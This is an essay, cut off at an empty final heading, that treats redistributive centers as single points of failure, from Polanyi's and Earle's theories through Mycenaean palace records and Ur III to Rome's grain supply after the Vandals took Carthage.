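# Centralized administrative systems as single points of failure, from palace economies to AI-run operations

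## What makes an administrative center a single point of failure?

A redistributive center is an institution that collects goods, labor or money from a population and allocates them back out. Temples, palaces, state granaries, planning ministries and ration offices have all done this. People who live on what a center hands out are at risk if it stops. The same concern now arises where shipping, payments and public administration run on AI models from a few companies. The harm a stoppage does varies a great deal, and it depends first on how much people were getting from the center while it worked.

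*The Great Transformation* (Polanyi, 1944) describes the New Kingdom of Egypt as a family household enlarged to the size of a country. Herdsmen, bakers, potters and weavers delivered their produce to storehouses. Officials registered it, and whatever the locality did not consume moved from smaller storehouses to larger ones until it reached the pharaoh's court. Rations flowed back out in amounts that depended on rank. If the officials stopped work, the potter would have no bread and the baker no grain, even if the country had plenty of grain, because it could reach the people who needed it only through those officials.

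### Pooling and mobilization

Polanyi called this movement of goods toward a center and out again "redistribution," and he called the social arrangement that makes it possible "centricity." He meant the idea to cover cases as different as a hunter who hands his catch to a headman for sharing, a chief in the Trobriand Islands of Melanesia who stores the villages' produce for feasts, and the Roman state's grain distributions.

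*Redistributive Economies from a Theoretical and Cross-Cultural Perspective* (Nakassis, Parkinson and Galaty, 2011) recounts how later anthropologists narrowed the concept of redistribution. Elman Service, the most influential of them, pictured a chief who moved goods among communities that each specialized in something different, so that every household depended on the whole. In this arrangement, called pooling, the center collects most of what people produce and hands it back to them to live on. Polanyi's own account of eighteenth-century Dahomey, in modern Benin, comes close to it. Royal administrators told farmers what to plant, and some districts grew only maize while others specialized in millet.

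Timothy Earle went to Hawai'i as a graduate student in 1971 to test Service's theory against the islands' chiefdoms, and the theory failed. Hawaiian chiefs did not carry food between specialized communities, because the communities were not specialized. Earle's *Case Study*, an essay on why the Hawaiian states had no cities, describes Waioli, a settlement of perhaps 100 people on Kaua'i in the mid-nineteenth century. In valleys like Waioli's, which ran about 10 kilometers from the mountains to the sea, families had irrigated fields, fishing and wild foods within reach and met their own basic needs. Households did specialize on the geologically younger islands to the east, where good farmland and good fishing could be far apart. But the farmers and fishers who fed each other belonged to the same extended family, and the food did not pass through the chief.

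Commoners owed the chiefs labor and specified goods in return for the right to farm. According to Earle's *Redistribution and the Political Economy* (2011), the chiefs used these for irrigation works and fishponds, for warriors, and for priests with their ceremonies and monuments. Earle called this mobilization, meaning redistribution in which the center draws off goods mainly to support its rulers, staff and projects. He wrote that it was "never a total economy". Nakassis and colleagues think mobilization describes most ancient cases, including the palaces of Bronze Age Greece, better than pooling does. Even Polanyi acknowledged that the storehouses of the archaic kingdoms served mainly officials, soldiers and the leisure class.

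When a pooling center stops, its whole population loses its food. If the center only mobilizes goods, the guards and craftsmen lose their food, but everyone else may simply stop paying a tax. Pooling can also protect people, because a shared store can carry households through a bad year. A mobilizing center, for its part, may provide services that people would eventually miss. Hawaiian chiefs spent some of their surplus on irrigation, though Earle found that the irrigation systems were small enough to need no central management, so farmers could probably have kept them going without a chief. The farmers had more to fear from a conquering chief, who would take over the land and claim the same dues.

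### Failure of one part, failure of the whole

Electropedia, the standard international vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines *single-point failure* (2015) as "system failure caused by the failure of only one of its constituent items". When people depend on a system for food, the definition also has to account for time. A single point of failure is then a part whose loss stops the whole service because nothing else can do its work in time. A granary is not a single point of failure if its neighbors can send grain within three days, but it is if snow closes its valley until April.

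The size of a part is a poor guide to whether it is a single point of failure. In *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) modeled the loss of each of 4,534 sites that support Ford's assembly plants in North America. Losing any one of 2,773 sites would not have reduced Ford's vehicle production, while losing any one of 408 would have had a very high impact. The amount Ford spent at a site did not predict the impact of losing it. One hidden risk was a cheap sensor that the purchasing staff had given little attention. Similarly, an administration's single point of failure may be a small office that has the only copy of a list.

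Centers also stop in different ways. Fire or an army can destroy the buildings, stocks and records together. Suppliers can stop delivering, leaving the office intact but its stocks shrinking. Or the center can stop coordinating others, so the farms, carts and workshops remain, but nobody tells their workers what to deliver or to whom. Simchi-Levi and colleagues argue that a disruption's impact often depends on how long it lasts, not on what caused it. That seems right for a factory waiting on a part, but the kind of loss still matters because it affects both how long the stoppage lasts and how much stock is left to cover it.

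### Four measures and an invented town

Four measures make it possible to compare one center with another:

- The dependence share is the fraction of a population, or of its consumption, that passes through the center.
- A substitute is another source or route that can take over the center's work.
- The buffer is the stock or slack that keeps people supplied after the center stops, measured in time.
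- Restart is the return of the service, by the old center or by something that replaces it.

The last two have close counterparts at Ford. Simchi-Levi and colleagues define "time to survive" as the longest a system can run without losing performance after a given part goes out of service, and "time to recover" as the time that part needs to return to full function. The system loses performance when the time to recover is longer than the time to survive.

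In an invented town, 1,000 people each eat a kilogram of grain a day. The town's only granary, filled by farms across the river, supplies 600 kilograms of this and the townspeople's own plots supply the other 400, so the dependence share is 60 percent. If the granary stops distributing grain, fishing and a nearby village can supply the equivalent of 200 kilograms a day, which leaves a gap of 400 kilograms a day. Households keep 12,000 kilograms at home, and the granary holds another 24,000.

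The buffer is the usable stock divided by the daily gap. The total shortfall is the daily gap multiplied by the number of days by which restart overruns the buffer. With some assumed restart times, the three kinds of loss come out like this:

| What happens | Usable stock | Buffer | Restart | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire destroys the granary and its grain | 12,000 kg | 30 days | 50 days | 20 days, 8,000 kg |
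| The bridge falls and deliveries stop | 36,000 kg | 90 days | 120 days | 30 days, 12,000 kg |
| The keeper dies, and nobody else knows who delivers and who draws | 12,000 kg until someone takes over | 30 days | 10 days | none |

In this town, the broken bridge leaves people short of grain for longer than the fire does, although the fire looks like the worst disaster. The keeper's death causes no shortage if somebody can rebuild his list within ten days. If rebuilding it took 50 days, people would go without as much grain as they do after the fire, even though the granary was full.

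An average dependence share may not show who would go hungry. Suppose 400 of the townspeople have no plots and draw all their food from the granary, while the other 600 draw a third of theirs. The average is still 60 percent. After the fire, once the household stores are gone, equal sharing would put everyone on 60 percent of a normal ration. But if the families with plots buy up the fish and the village grain, they eat as before and the other 400 have no food.

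If the granary is instead a mobilizing center, which takes a small part of the town's harvest to feed 50 guards and clerks, the dependence share drops to 5 percent. A fire would be a disaster for those 50, but the other 950 people would keep more of their harvest, unless only the guards had protected them from raiders.

Real cases are harder to assess than the town because ration lists record who received grain but not what else those people ate. Nakassis and colleagues point out that even under the kings of Ur, around 2000 BC, when the Mesopotamian ration system was at its most extensive, most laborers on rations worked for the state only part of the time and must have had other support. Historians once took the ration lists of temples and palaces as proof that whole cities depended on the center.

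Substitutes are easy to overcount. Simchi-Levi and colleagues note that when a supplier fails, its other customers turn to the same backups, which then become congested. A backup may also fail along with the thing it backs up. If a drought ruins the farms across the river, the nearby village probably has no grain to spare either. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several suppliers that seem separate. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, concludes that no number of backups can reduce the chance of total failure below the chance of the shared cause.

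Estimates of restart time tend to be too short. Ford's suppliers could be optimistic about how fast they would recover, so the modelers looked first for parts with a short time to survive, where a wrong estimate would do the most damage. Their model also assumed that the company would respond to each loss as well as possible, moving stock and redirecting supply to limit the harm, which a frightened town will not manage. Calculations like those in the table are therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast.

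Even so, the method has had one public success. In February 2020, Simchi-Levi and a colleague used it to estimate when typical companies would run out of parts because of COVID-19, and they predicted a wave of factory shutdowns in the United States and Europe in mid-March. According to Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026), press reports in the week of March 16 confirmed the prediction. This is a single forecast, and Purdue now employs Simchi-Levi, but the result suggests that analysts can use stocks and recovery times to predict, some weeks ahead, when a shortage will occur.

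### The problem of cause

The effects of losing an administrative center are hard to isolate because nobody shuts one down as an experiment. Centers usually fall during a war, a drought or a political breakup, any of which can impoverish people on its own. If a population shrinks after its palace burns, the cause may be the loss of the palace or the war in which it burned. The decline can also come first, as when a run of bad harvests starves the villages, they stop making deliveries to the center, and the center then falls.

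Archaeologists face a similar problem when they try to link ancient collapses to climate, and *Correlation Is Not Enough* (Contreras, 2017) explains why it is hard to solve. Most climate records cover whole regions and are precise to a century at best, while people make decisions locally and from year to year, so two events that look simultaneous may be generations apart. Different causes can also leave the same traces in the ground, and many studies never specify how the change in climate is supposed to have caused the collapse.

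A mobilizing center pays for monuments and fine metalwork, so their disappearance when it falls does not show whether farmers went hungry. According to LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2017) of *Against the Grain*, its author, the political scientist James C. Scott, thinks the "dark ages" after early states fell may even have improved people's lives. Part of the evidence is that people who depended on grain were smaller and less well nourished than hunter-gatherers. However, this evidence compares two ways of getting food and does not track any one population through the loss of its state.

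Better data help only partly, as the modern case of Somalia shows. Its government collapsed in 1991. *Better off stateless* (Leeson 2007) compared 18 indicators of development before and after the collapse, found that nearly all had improved, and concluded that the state had been doing its citizens more harm than good. We would expect this result from the loss of a center that mostly took from its citizens. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the collapse from those of other changes in the same years, including changes that reached all of Africa. *Somalia after state collapse* (Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh) partly addressed this problem by comparing Somalia with other African countries over both periods. It found that Somalia was still poor but that its relative position had improved. This method removes the trends those countries shared, but not the effects of other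 changes peculiar to Somalia.

*Moral Collapse and State Failure* (2020) examines a sample of 30 premodern states. Those that scored high on good government, a measure that includes public goods and limits on rulers, lasted about as long as autocratic ones. But most of them lost much of their population, farming and trade when they fell, while the autocratic states more often declined with only minor damage to these (p = 0.04, from 19 cases). So people may lose more when the center that fails was one that served them. The sample is small, and the score measures the quality of government, not how many people the state fed. The proposed explanation is that good government had drawn people into wider markets and more specialized occupations, which collapsed with the state. If that is right, people can depend heavily on a center that doesn't feed them directly.

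Science's *Collapse?* reports that the archaeologist Colin Renfrew and others consider complex societies remarkably well insulated from "single-point failures", meaning one devastating drought or epidemic. But a society could survive most droughts and still have one office it cannot do without, though a record of surviving many different shocks is some evidence that no such office existed.

The four measures can help show whether the loss of the center caused the hardship in a particular case. If it did, the people with the highest dependence share should have suffered most, and neighbors who went through the same war or drought without relying on the center should have suffered less. Hunger should have begun at about the time the buffer ran out and eased with restart. Ration lists and price records dated by month can support this test, but an ash layer that can be dated only to within a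 century is too imprecise.

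## How much did people in Bronze Age Greece depend on the palaces?

The palaces of Mycenaean Greece were the seats of small kingdoms on the Greek mainland and Crete. Fires destroyed the mainland palaces around 1200 BC and baked the clay tablets on which palace clerks kept their accounts, including ration lists. The clerks wrote in Linear B, a script for an early form of Greek. The tablets were temporary notes, so those that survive are mostly from a palace's last year. The two large archives come from Pylos, in Messenia in southwestern Greece, and from Knossos on Crete, where the tablets are older. Palaima (2004) counts about 1,000 tablets at Pylos, written by just over thirty scribes and covering 16 districts and some 240 sites.

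### What the clerks wrote down

Many of the Pylos tablets deal with taxes, which each district owed the palace in goods such as hides, honey and spices. Halstead, in *The Mycenaean Palatial Economy*, points out that all the districts owed the same goods in the same proportions, whereas a palace that pooled the products of specialized districts would have collected different goods from each. The palace taxed even metalworkers in hides and cloth. Grain does not appear among the taxes, and the palaces seem to have grown their own.

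The palace gave food to some of its staff, such as servants and textile workers, and gave smiths, soldiers and hunters land to feed themselves from. Smiths also received bronze to work. All the bronze recorded in the Pylos tablets comes to about a ton, roughly the weight of copper on one modest ship that sank off Cape Gelidonya in Turkey. Other tablets record offerings to the gods, as well as the oxen and pigs that herdsmen fattened for sacrifices and feasts. Excavators found 500 to 600 plain drinking cups in a pantry next to the archive rooms at Pylos, which suggests to Halstead that the palace entertained fairly humble visitors.

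The palace at Knossos controlled more than 60,000 sheep kept for their wool. Its clerks set targets for wool and lambs and recorded any shortfall. The usual target was one lamb per ewe per year, which a shepherd would probably meet only in a good year. Shepherds seem to have received neither rations nor land. Halstead suspects that they made up shortfalls from their own animals and were working off debts to the palace.

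The flocks yielded an estimated 30 to 50 tons of wool a year, according to *Demographic and Domestic Economic Change in Early Greece* (Murray, 2017). The palace distributed this wool to groups of women. The Knossos tablets list about 500 women, and there may have been twice as many. Under a system called *ta-ra-si-ja*, each worker received a measured amount of material and owed a set amount of finished goods. Montecchi (2012) cites signs that cloth-making at Pylos ran the same way, though a few scholars have read *ta-ra-si-ja* as the name of a tribute.

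The palace at Knossos fed women while they made cloth. The Ashmolean Museum's *Textile worker tablet* lists grain for them, and a moon sign indicates that the rations were monthly. The cloth then went to the palace for finishing. The palace sent it out again, probably for exchange, and officials may have worn certain kinds as a mark of rank.

If the palace had stopped working, these women would have lost both their wool and their food. The shepherds would still have had their flocks, but nobody would have come to count the lambs. Some other cloth producers were in a better position. Nakassis and colleagues mention a male weaver whom the palace paid in grain, far more than he needed to live on. He would have lost a good income, but he may well have had other means of support.

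### What the clerks left out

In 1957 the historian M. I. Finley described a huge palace operation that fixed "all personnel and all activities, all movements of both persons and goods". According to Nakassis and colleagues, Finley and other early scholars of the tablets relied heavily on the Assyriologist Deimel's 1931 account of Mesopotamia, in which the temple owned all the land and everyone worked for it in return for rations. If Pylos had been like that, the fire would have cut off the whole kingdom's food.

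Halstead compared the tablets with what archaeologists dig up. The tablets have no entries for beans, lentils or other pulses, yet charred pulses turn up in both villages and palaces. The livestock the clerks recorded were mainly sheep, but animal bones show a more even mix of sheep, goats, pigs and cattle. Potters hardly appear in the tablets, although the palace at Pylos used enormous quantities of plain pottery. So people were growing beans, raising pigs and making pots without clerks recording it, and some of what they produced reached the palace anyway, presumably through exchange.

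The Knossos clerks recorded a wheat harvest of about 800 tons at Dawo, in the Mesara plain of southern Crete. If this was a tax of one-tenth, the taxed fields must have covered about 10,000 hectares, or 20,000 if farmers left half their land fallow each year. The entire plain covers 22,500 hectares, and ordinary farmers grew many things besides wheat. But a palace estate could have produced the 800 tons from less than 1,000 hectares under crop. Halstead concludes that the palace grew this wheat itself and left most farmers' grain alone.

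The palace still needed those farmers at harvest time. Reaping the Dawo wheat would have taken about 20,000 working days within a few weeks, and nothing in the tablets suggests that the palace used its own staff for this. If it hired villagers and paid them in grain at the threshing floor, the payment would not appear in the accounts. Villagers may therefore have earned some of their food from the palace without appearing on a ration list.

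An argument from gaps has a weakness, since a clerk may have had other reasons for leaving something out. But the seeds, bones and pots also suggest a large economy outside the palace, and that evidence doesn't depend on what clerks recorded. Halstead's assumption that Crete and the mainland worked in basically the same way is less secure. Timonen and Brysbaert (2021), in *Saving Up for a Rainy Day?*, note that Pylos and Knossos used and administered land differently.

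Nakassis and colleagues accept Halstead's account of palace finances and go further by proposing to stop calling these economies redistributive, because the word covers both the woman on subsistence rations and the well-paid weaver. They would rather ask who received what, and on what terms. This seems right for measuring dependence, since we can't tell from the label who would have gone hungry without the palaces.

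### How many people lived on rations?

Halstead estimates that about 4,000 people served the palace at Pylos. About a third of them, some 1,300, drew food rations, and the rest held land. He also cites an estimate that the 4,000 were perhaps as little as 8 percent of the population, which implies a kingdom of about 50,000 people. On these figures, less than 3 percent of the population lived on palace rations.

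The staff count comes from adding up the groups in the tablets and is close to Palaima's figure of 4,000 to 5,000 individuals mentioned. The population estimate is much less certain because it depends on the number and size of the settlements surveyors have found. If the kingdom had only 25,000 people, the share on rations would be about 5 percent. Many of the 4,000 probably worked for the palace only part of the time.

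The number is larger if families are included. If each of the roughly 2,700 landholders had a household of five, more than a quarter of the population would have lived on land held through the palace. They were safer than the textile workers because their fields could still produce food after the office that granted the land had burned down, but they would have needed others to respect their claim to it.

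### Bad harvests

Most farmers fed themselves in an ordinary year, but Halstead concludes that they must have relied on the palace for help after a bad harvest. He argues that the palaces had weakened farmers' own protection against shortage. Palace flocks competed with household animals for pasture and herders, palace control of land may have kept farmers from growing a surplus, and the palaces consumed grain and pulses that families could otherwise have stored.

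No tablet records such help, so Halstead can show only that the palace had the means to give it. Knossos took in enough grain for at least 4,000 people a year and issued rations to at least 2,000. It also removed about 10,000 old sheep from its wool flocks each year, enough to feed 500 people for a year or 2,000 for three months. That could have saved some villages, but not fed a whole region through a famine.

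The storerooms at Mycenae, in the Argive Plain of the northeastern Peloponnese, suggest the same. A complex near the citadel's main gate may have been a granary with room for at least 700,000 liters. Timonen and Brysbaert calculate that it could have fed 2,800 to 3,500 people for a year. They put the population of the plain at 20,000 to 25,000, so a full granary would have fed everyone there for only six to nine weeks. The complex was destroyed within a few decades of being built. Ordinary households probably had stores that lasted longer. Farming families in recent times have stored enough for one or two years at most, and most Bronze Age storage seems to have served single households or small communities.

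The women on monthly rations had the shortest buffer. Unless they had saved some grain, they would have run out within a month of their last ration.

### After the fires

Nobody rebuilt the palaces, and their system of records disappeared with them. *The Collapse of Palatial Society in LBA Greece and the Postpalatial Period* (Middleton 2008) collects the results of surveys in which archaeologists walked the countryside looking for datable pottery. The best known, the Minnesota survey of Messenia, found 168 habitation sites from the period up to about 1200 BC but only 16 with pottery from the period that followed, three of them uncertain. The table adds two other regions from Middleton and a count for Greece as a whole from Murray.

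| Area | Sites before the destructions | Sites in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| Messenia | 168 | 13 to 16 |
| Laconia | 52 | 9 to 16 |
| Boeotia | about 40 | about 20 |
| Greece as a whole | 296 | 134 |

These counts probably exaggerate the loss of people. The 168 Messenian sites cover about four centuries, and people did not necessarily live at all of them at once. Surveyors also need a decorated piece or a distinctive rim to date a pot to the years just after the palaces, and such pieces are rare on the surface. A plain cup stem could come from the palace period or the years after it. If families moved from ten hamlets into one village, the count would fall by nine even if no one had died. Surveyors can also miss small sites. In Boeotia, earlier work had suggested one prehistoric site per 33 square kilometers, but a closer search found about one per 1.6.

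Still, a second and more intensive survey around Pylos also found very little pottery from the later period. Potters elsewhere in Greece kept making large amounts of plain wheel-made pottery, so people living near Pylos should have left some behind. Messenia probably lost a large part of its population, even if much less than the nine-tenths that the site counts seem to show.

Murray estimates that the population of Greece fell by 40 to 60 percent between the late thirteenth and the late eleventh century BC. For the earlier date, she assumes about fifteen palace centers of 60 hectares each, with 200 people per hectare, which gives 180,000 townspeople. She adds two and a half country people for each townsperson, for a total of roughly 600,000. For the later date, she starts from two million Greeks in the fourth century BC and works backward at a growth rate of 0.3 percent a year to get about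 330,000 in 1000 BC.

The result depends heavily on that growth rate. At 0.25 percent a year, Murray's table gives a population of 440,000 in 1000 BC, down about a quarter from 600,000. At 0.45 percent it gives 130,000, a fall of more than three-quarters, though she thinks such low numbers are probably wrong. Some archaeologists deny a drastic decline and argue that people dispersed, or that we fail to recognize their pottery. Murray replies that they offer no numbers and no better explanation for why so little survives. A substantial decline seems likely to me too, because many kinds of evidence become scarcer at the same time, but the figure of 40 to 60 percent is a careful guess.

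The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. Murray considers both a sudden crash after the fires and a slow loss over two centuries. If people had starved because the palace stopped feeding them, deaths would have peaked within a year or two, when the stores ran out. A population that halves over 200 years shrinks by only about a third of a percent a year, which hardly anyone would have noticed. The pottery is not dated precisely enough to show which happened.

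In either case, lost rations cannot explain the decline directly, because too few people lived on them. If the end of the palaces caused most of the decline, it must have done so in other ways, such as by removing help in bad years or protection from raiders.

Evidence from elsewhere in Greece gives some support to this. At Tiryns, in the Argive Plain, a large settlement thrived after its palace had fallen, though Middleton calls this exceptional on the mainland. Achaea, in the northern Peloponnese, and islands such as Naxos, Paros and Rhodes may even have gained people. Middleton argues that regions without palaces did not collapse, although the changes around them affected their inhabitants too. This is roughly what we would expect if dependence on palaces did harm. But attackers would also have had more reason to go to places with palaces. Achaea and the islands also offered a substitute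 for the palace regions to people who could reach them, and some of the newcomers there may have been refugees from those regions.

The trades that had served the palaces suffered most. Murray finds no evidence that anyone went on making luxury goods, and words for wheelwrights and perfume boilers dropped out of the language. Under the palaces, many settlements had not made their own pottery or textiles. Palace production never resumed after the collapse, but more villages and households made these everyday goods themselves, on a small scale.

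### Over-specialization, drought, war and trade

*On the Negative Aspects of the Mycenaean Palace System* (Deger-Jalkotzy 1996) argues that the palaces were fatally over-centralized. In her view, their territories were too small to support the building of monuments and feed the palaces' dependents, so the rulers overtaxed the people and wore out the soil. Once something hit the center, the system "collapsed like a house of cards". This explains well why the administration disappeared all at once. It explains less well what happened to the population, since the dependents at Pylos were perhaps a twelfth of the people and most of them had land.

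The monuments also seem to have taken less labor than their size suggests. Timonen and Brysbaert estimate that building the citadels of Mycenae, Tiryns and Midea, a dam and two great tombs would have kept 100 people busy for 17.6 years. The plain had at least 8,000 working adults. Spread over the thirteenth century, the work comes to about 0.2 percent of their labor. The estimate leaves out other buildings and some of the work, but even ten times as much work would have taken only 2 percent.

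Drought could have hurt everyone, whether or not they depended on a palace. Timonen and Brysbaert calculate that the Argive Plain could feed about 35,000 people in a normal year, although estimates based on different crop yields run from 14,000 to 52,000. A typical bad harvest, 30 percent below normal, would still have fed about 25,000, which was enough for the population. After a near-total failure, the plain could have fed only about 16,000. Household stores could have covered that gap for a year or two, but several such years in a row would have meant famine.

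The timing of the droughts is uncertain. Cave deposits in the southern and western Peloponnese show a severe dry spell of about 20 years around 1250 BC and a longer drying from about 1150 BC. Other records, from the central and northeastern Peloponnese, suggest a fairly stable and humid climate in the decades before the palaces fell. Stockholm University's *Unravelling the climate behind the collapse of Bronze Age civilizations* (2026) describes how Katherine Power and Qiong Zhang used a climate model to reconstruct the past 8,000 years in the Mediterranean. They found that the worst droughts came when several natural climate cycles coincided, on top of a slow drying trend. This helps explain how such droughts could arise, but we cannot tell from a regional model whether the rains failed at Pylos in the years before the fire. Power told the German broadcaster DW that we do not necessarily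 know why people moved in this period, and offered the worsening climate as a potential reason.

War or revolt fits the burned buildings best. Proto Thema's *Mycenaean civilisation might have collapsed due to uprising or invasion* (2018) reports a study that judged a destructive earthquake at Tiryns and Midea unlikely. Halstead has suggested elsewhere that the palaces' own subjects rose against them. Deger-Jalkotzy thinks the taxes and forced labor make unrest plausible, but finds no proof of a revolution in the tablets or ruins. Long fighting between neighbors could also have driven farmers off their land for generations, which would fit a slow decline.

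Deger-Jalkotzy considered the breakdown of Mediterranean trade a worse threat to the palaces than earthquakes or unrest. Murray disagrees. She counts 209 imported objects from the last century of the palaces and 111 from the period after, but she estimates that the population also halved, so imports per person barely changed. In her view, Greeks imported less because there were fewer of them. However, these counts are very small, and Greek exports fell much further, almost vanishing later. The palace tablets cannot settle the matter because, as Petrakis (2025) observes, they contain notoriously few references to overseas trade.

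These causes could have acted together. Molloy, an archaeologist who studies the crisis across Europe, argues that climate change acted as a "force multiplier" after societies had begun to break down for other reasons. His argument fits Messenia reasonably well. If violence destroyed the palace and the climate turned drier some fifty years later, farmers would have faced bad harvests without whatever relief the palace used to give. I think this is more likely than a famine caused by the fire itself, although it assumes that the palace gave relief, which no tablet records.

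### The most centralized case: Ur III

Finley's picture fits Mesopotamia under the kings of Ur, a state historians call Ur III, better. Nakassis and colleagues cite the Assyriologist Renger, who argues that the state's redistributive system covered most of the population. But some households and some private and communal land lay outside the system, though scholars disagree about how much. Adams thinks administrators watched only a few points in the economy, chosen for what the state wanted to extract.

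Even if Renger is right about how many people the ration system covered, the system may not have supplied most of their food, because most of its workers were part-time. If 60 percent of the population drew full rations for half the year, the state would have provided about 30 percent of the population's food. That is ten times the share at Pylos, and enough to cause widespread hunger if it stopped suddenly. But most of those workers would also have had another source of food, which the textile women of Knossos may not have had.

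## What happened to Rome when African grain stopped arriving as tax?

Mycenaean farmers could still feed themselves after a palace burned, but most people in the city of Rome grew no grain. In the first and second centuries AD the city had between 700,000 and a million inhabitants, and nearly all their wheat came by ship, much of it as tax. The Romans called the state's supply system the *annona*. By the early fifth century it drew mainly on North Africa, above all the region around Carthage in modern Tunisia. The Vandals captured Carthage in 439. A little over a century later, Rome had perhaps 50,000 inhabitants.

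According to *Vandal Kingdom* (2019), historians since Edward Gibbon have seen the loss of Africa as the "deathblow" to the Western Roman Empire. But an empire can run out of money while its capital still has enough food, so the effect on the city of Rome needs separate evidence.

### From the farm to the bread line

Farmers paid the grain as a tax in kind. In Egypt they had to finish the harvest before the Nile flooded in June. Barges carried the grain down the river to Alexandria, where inspectors checked its quality. North Africa had no navigable rivers, and an ox-cart could haul only 350 to 500 kilograms, so the grain there probably came from land close to the ports.

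The state hired private shipowners to carry the tax grain. By the fourth century these men belonged to hereditary corporations, which had to transport it in return for exemptions from other duties. The voyage from Carthage took about nine days. Ships from Alexandria sailed against the wind for one or two months, so a big freighter could make only one round trip a year. In the early empire, Rome's whole grain supply required some 2,000 to 3,000 voyages a year.

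The ships unloaded at Portus, an artificial harbor near the mouth of the Tiber, where porters carried the sacks into warehouses. Men or animals then hauled the grain by barge 30 kilometers upriver to more warehouses in Rome. Few ships sailed in winter, so the autumn's stocks had to last until spring, when the state's stores were usually very low. The historian Tacitus reports that in AD 51 the city had only fifteen days of food left, and that a mild winter saved it by letting ships through.

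At first, men on the dole exchanged tickets for a monthly ration of grain. By the late third century they got bread instead, which officials handed out from steps in many parts of the city, and the emperor Aurelian added free pork. The prefect of the *annona* ran daily operations. By the early fifth century he probably answered to the urban prefect, the senator who governed the city (Salzman 2021, *Responses to the Sack of Rome in 410*).

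### How much of the grain was free?

The emperor Augustus limited the dole to about 200,000 adult male citizens, who each received 60 modii of wheat a year. A modius of wheat weighs about 6.7 kilograms, so each ration came to about 400 kilograms and the whole dole to about 80,000 tonnes. A million people eating 250 kilograms each a year would have needed 250,000 tonnes, so on these figures the dole supplied about a third of the city's grain.

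The share depends on the size of the city and on how much people ate. If Rome had 750,000 inhabitants who each ate 200 kilograms a year, it needed only 150,000 tonnes, and the same dole would have covered more than half of that.

One ration was plenty for two people but too little for three. A family of four with a single ticket would have received about 40 percent of its grain free and bought the rest. Families without a ticket bought all their grain from merchants or from the estates of senators. They still benefited from the tax grain, because the state sold some of it, which kept prices down. Some historians think private trade also relied on the tax fleet, since shipowners could load their own goods alongside the state's grain. The dole is therefore a minimum estimate of how much of Rome's food passed through the state's system.

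### Fewer places to turn

In the first century, Rome's two main sources of grain were Africa and Egypt. The writer Josephus claimed that Africa fed the city for eight months of the year and Egypt for four, which leaves out Sicily but gives an idea of the balance. If one region's harvest failed, the other's might make up part of the loss.

The emperor Constantine founded Constantinople, a new capital on the Bosporus, in 330 and soon began sending Egypt's grain there. World History Encyclopedia's *North Africa's Place in the Mediterranean Economy of Late Antiquity* describes how this left Africa as Rome's main source. Sicily, Sardinia and southern Italy also grew more grain for the city during the fourth century, and some Egyptian grain may have kept reaching it for another hundred years.

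Within a few years, two commanders used control of the grain supply as leverage over Rome. Alaric, who led an army of Goths that the western emperor Honorius had failed to pay, besieged the city in 408 and starved its inhabitants until the Senate bought him off. In the winter of 409 he seized Portus and its granaries. According to Salzman, the Senate, facing famine and possible food riots, accepted all his demands and recognized a rival emperor, the senator Attalus.

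Attalus needed Africa's grain, but the commander there, Heraclian, stayed loyal to Honorius and stopped the grain ships. The blockade ended Attalus's regime in 410, according to Wijnendaele in *Heraclianus (413 C.E.)*. Alaric deposed Attalus, the emperor he had backed, then besieged Rome again and sacked it that August.

Three years later Heraclian rebelled and held back grain that the government had promised to the Goths. When the Goths made peace with the government in 416, they received 600,000 modii, which Wijnendaele thinks only Africa could have spared. That is about 4,000 tonnes, or roughly two weeks' food for a city of 400,000. If he is right, Rome's other suppliers had very little surplus.

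### The Vandals take the tax

The Vandals crossed from Spain to Africa in 429 and later made a treaty with Rome. They broke it on October 19, 439, by taking Carthage without a declaration of war, according to Wikipedia's *Capture of Carthage (439)*. The eastern emperor sent a fleet in 441, but it got no farther than Sicily. In 442 a new treaty gave the Vandals the richest grain provinces and left Rome some poorer land to the west.

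*Settlement and Taxes* (Von Rummel, 2011) dates the collapse of the "huge apparatus" that had supplied Rome to the fall of Carthage in 439. The end may have been more gradual, since *The Annona and Rome* (2010), a blog post about a conference paper by the historian Jason Linn, says the Vandals kept the grain fleet going until 442 and then sent less. Any remaining deliveries probably ended in 455, when the emperor Valentinian III died and the Vandals sacked Rome.

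Rome lost its grain deliveries, but the offices and warehouses in Rome and the farms in Africa remained. Von Rummel points out that the resources and most of the skilled people stayed in Africa. The Roman state could no longer order anyone there to send anything.

The Vandals also built a fleet. EBSCO's *Vandals Seize Carthage* notes that they came to hold Sicily, Sardinia and Corsica, although they gave up most of Sicily in the 470s. These islands were the obvious alternative sources of grain. One enemy with a navy could therefore cut off several suppliers at once, which is a common-cause failure.

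### Counting Romans by their pork

No census of late antique Rome survives, so historians estimate the city's population partly from laws on the free distribution of pork. A law of 419 granted each recipient five pounds a month for five months, or 25 pounds a year. The yearly total was about three million pounds, which implies 120,000 recipients. The historian Elio Lo Cascio assumed that the dole reached the same fraction of the population as in the early empire, and estimated almost 500,000 people. Salzman gives a range of 300,000 to 500,000.

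Laws of 367 and 452 also give totals for pork. For all three years, the table uses the ration from 419 and the range of ratios behind Salzman's estimate.

| Year | Pork issued | Implied recipients | Implied population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 367 | about 6 million pounds | 240,000 | 600,000 to 1,000,000 |
| 419 | about 3 million pounds | 120,000 | 300,000 to 500,000 |
| 452 | 3.6 million pounds | 144,000 | 360,000 to 600,000 |

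If these figures are even roughly right, the city lost half its people before the Vandals reached Carthage, most likely around the sack of 410. Its population then grew a little and was still growing or holding steady ten years after the treaty of 442.

Population estimates based on Rome's pork rations are uncertain, because the ration may have changed between 367 and 419 and an emperor could order pork for more people than lived in the city. In 414 or 415 the urban prefect asked for more food because he had enrolled 14,000 new inhabitants in one day. Some historians take this as a sign that refugees were coming home, but Nicholas Purcell sees it as a show of generosity by an emperor who wanted people to forget the sack. The pork total for 452 suggests that Rome still had a great many people, but because the pork came from southern Italy, the total doesn't show whether they had enough bread.

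The steepest fall came later. In Dey's *401–552* (2021), the population drops from over half a million around 410 to about 50,000 by the middle of the sixth century. Historians have no ration laws from which to estimate the later number, so they infer it largely from how much of the city people still used. A fall from 400,000 in 452 to 50,000 in 552 would have averaged about 2 percent a year. The real decline was surely less even, because the century ended with a war between Goths and Byzantines in which armies repeatedly besieged Rome.

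### What the dockworkers ate

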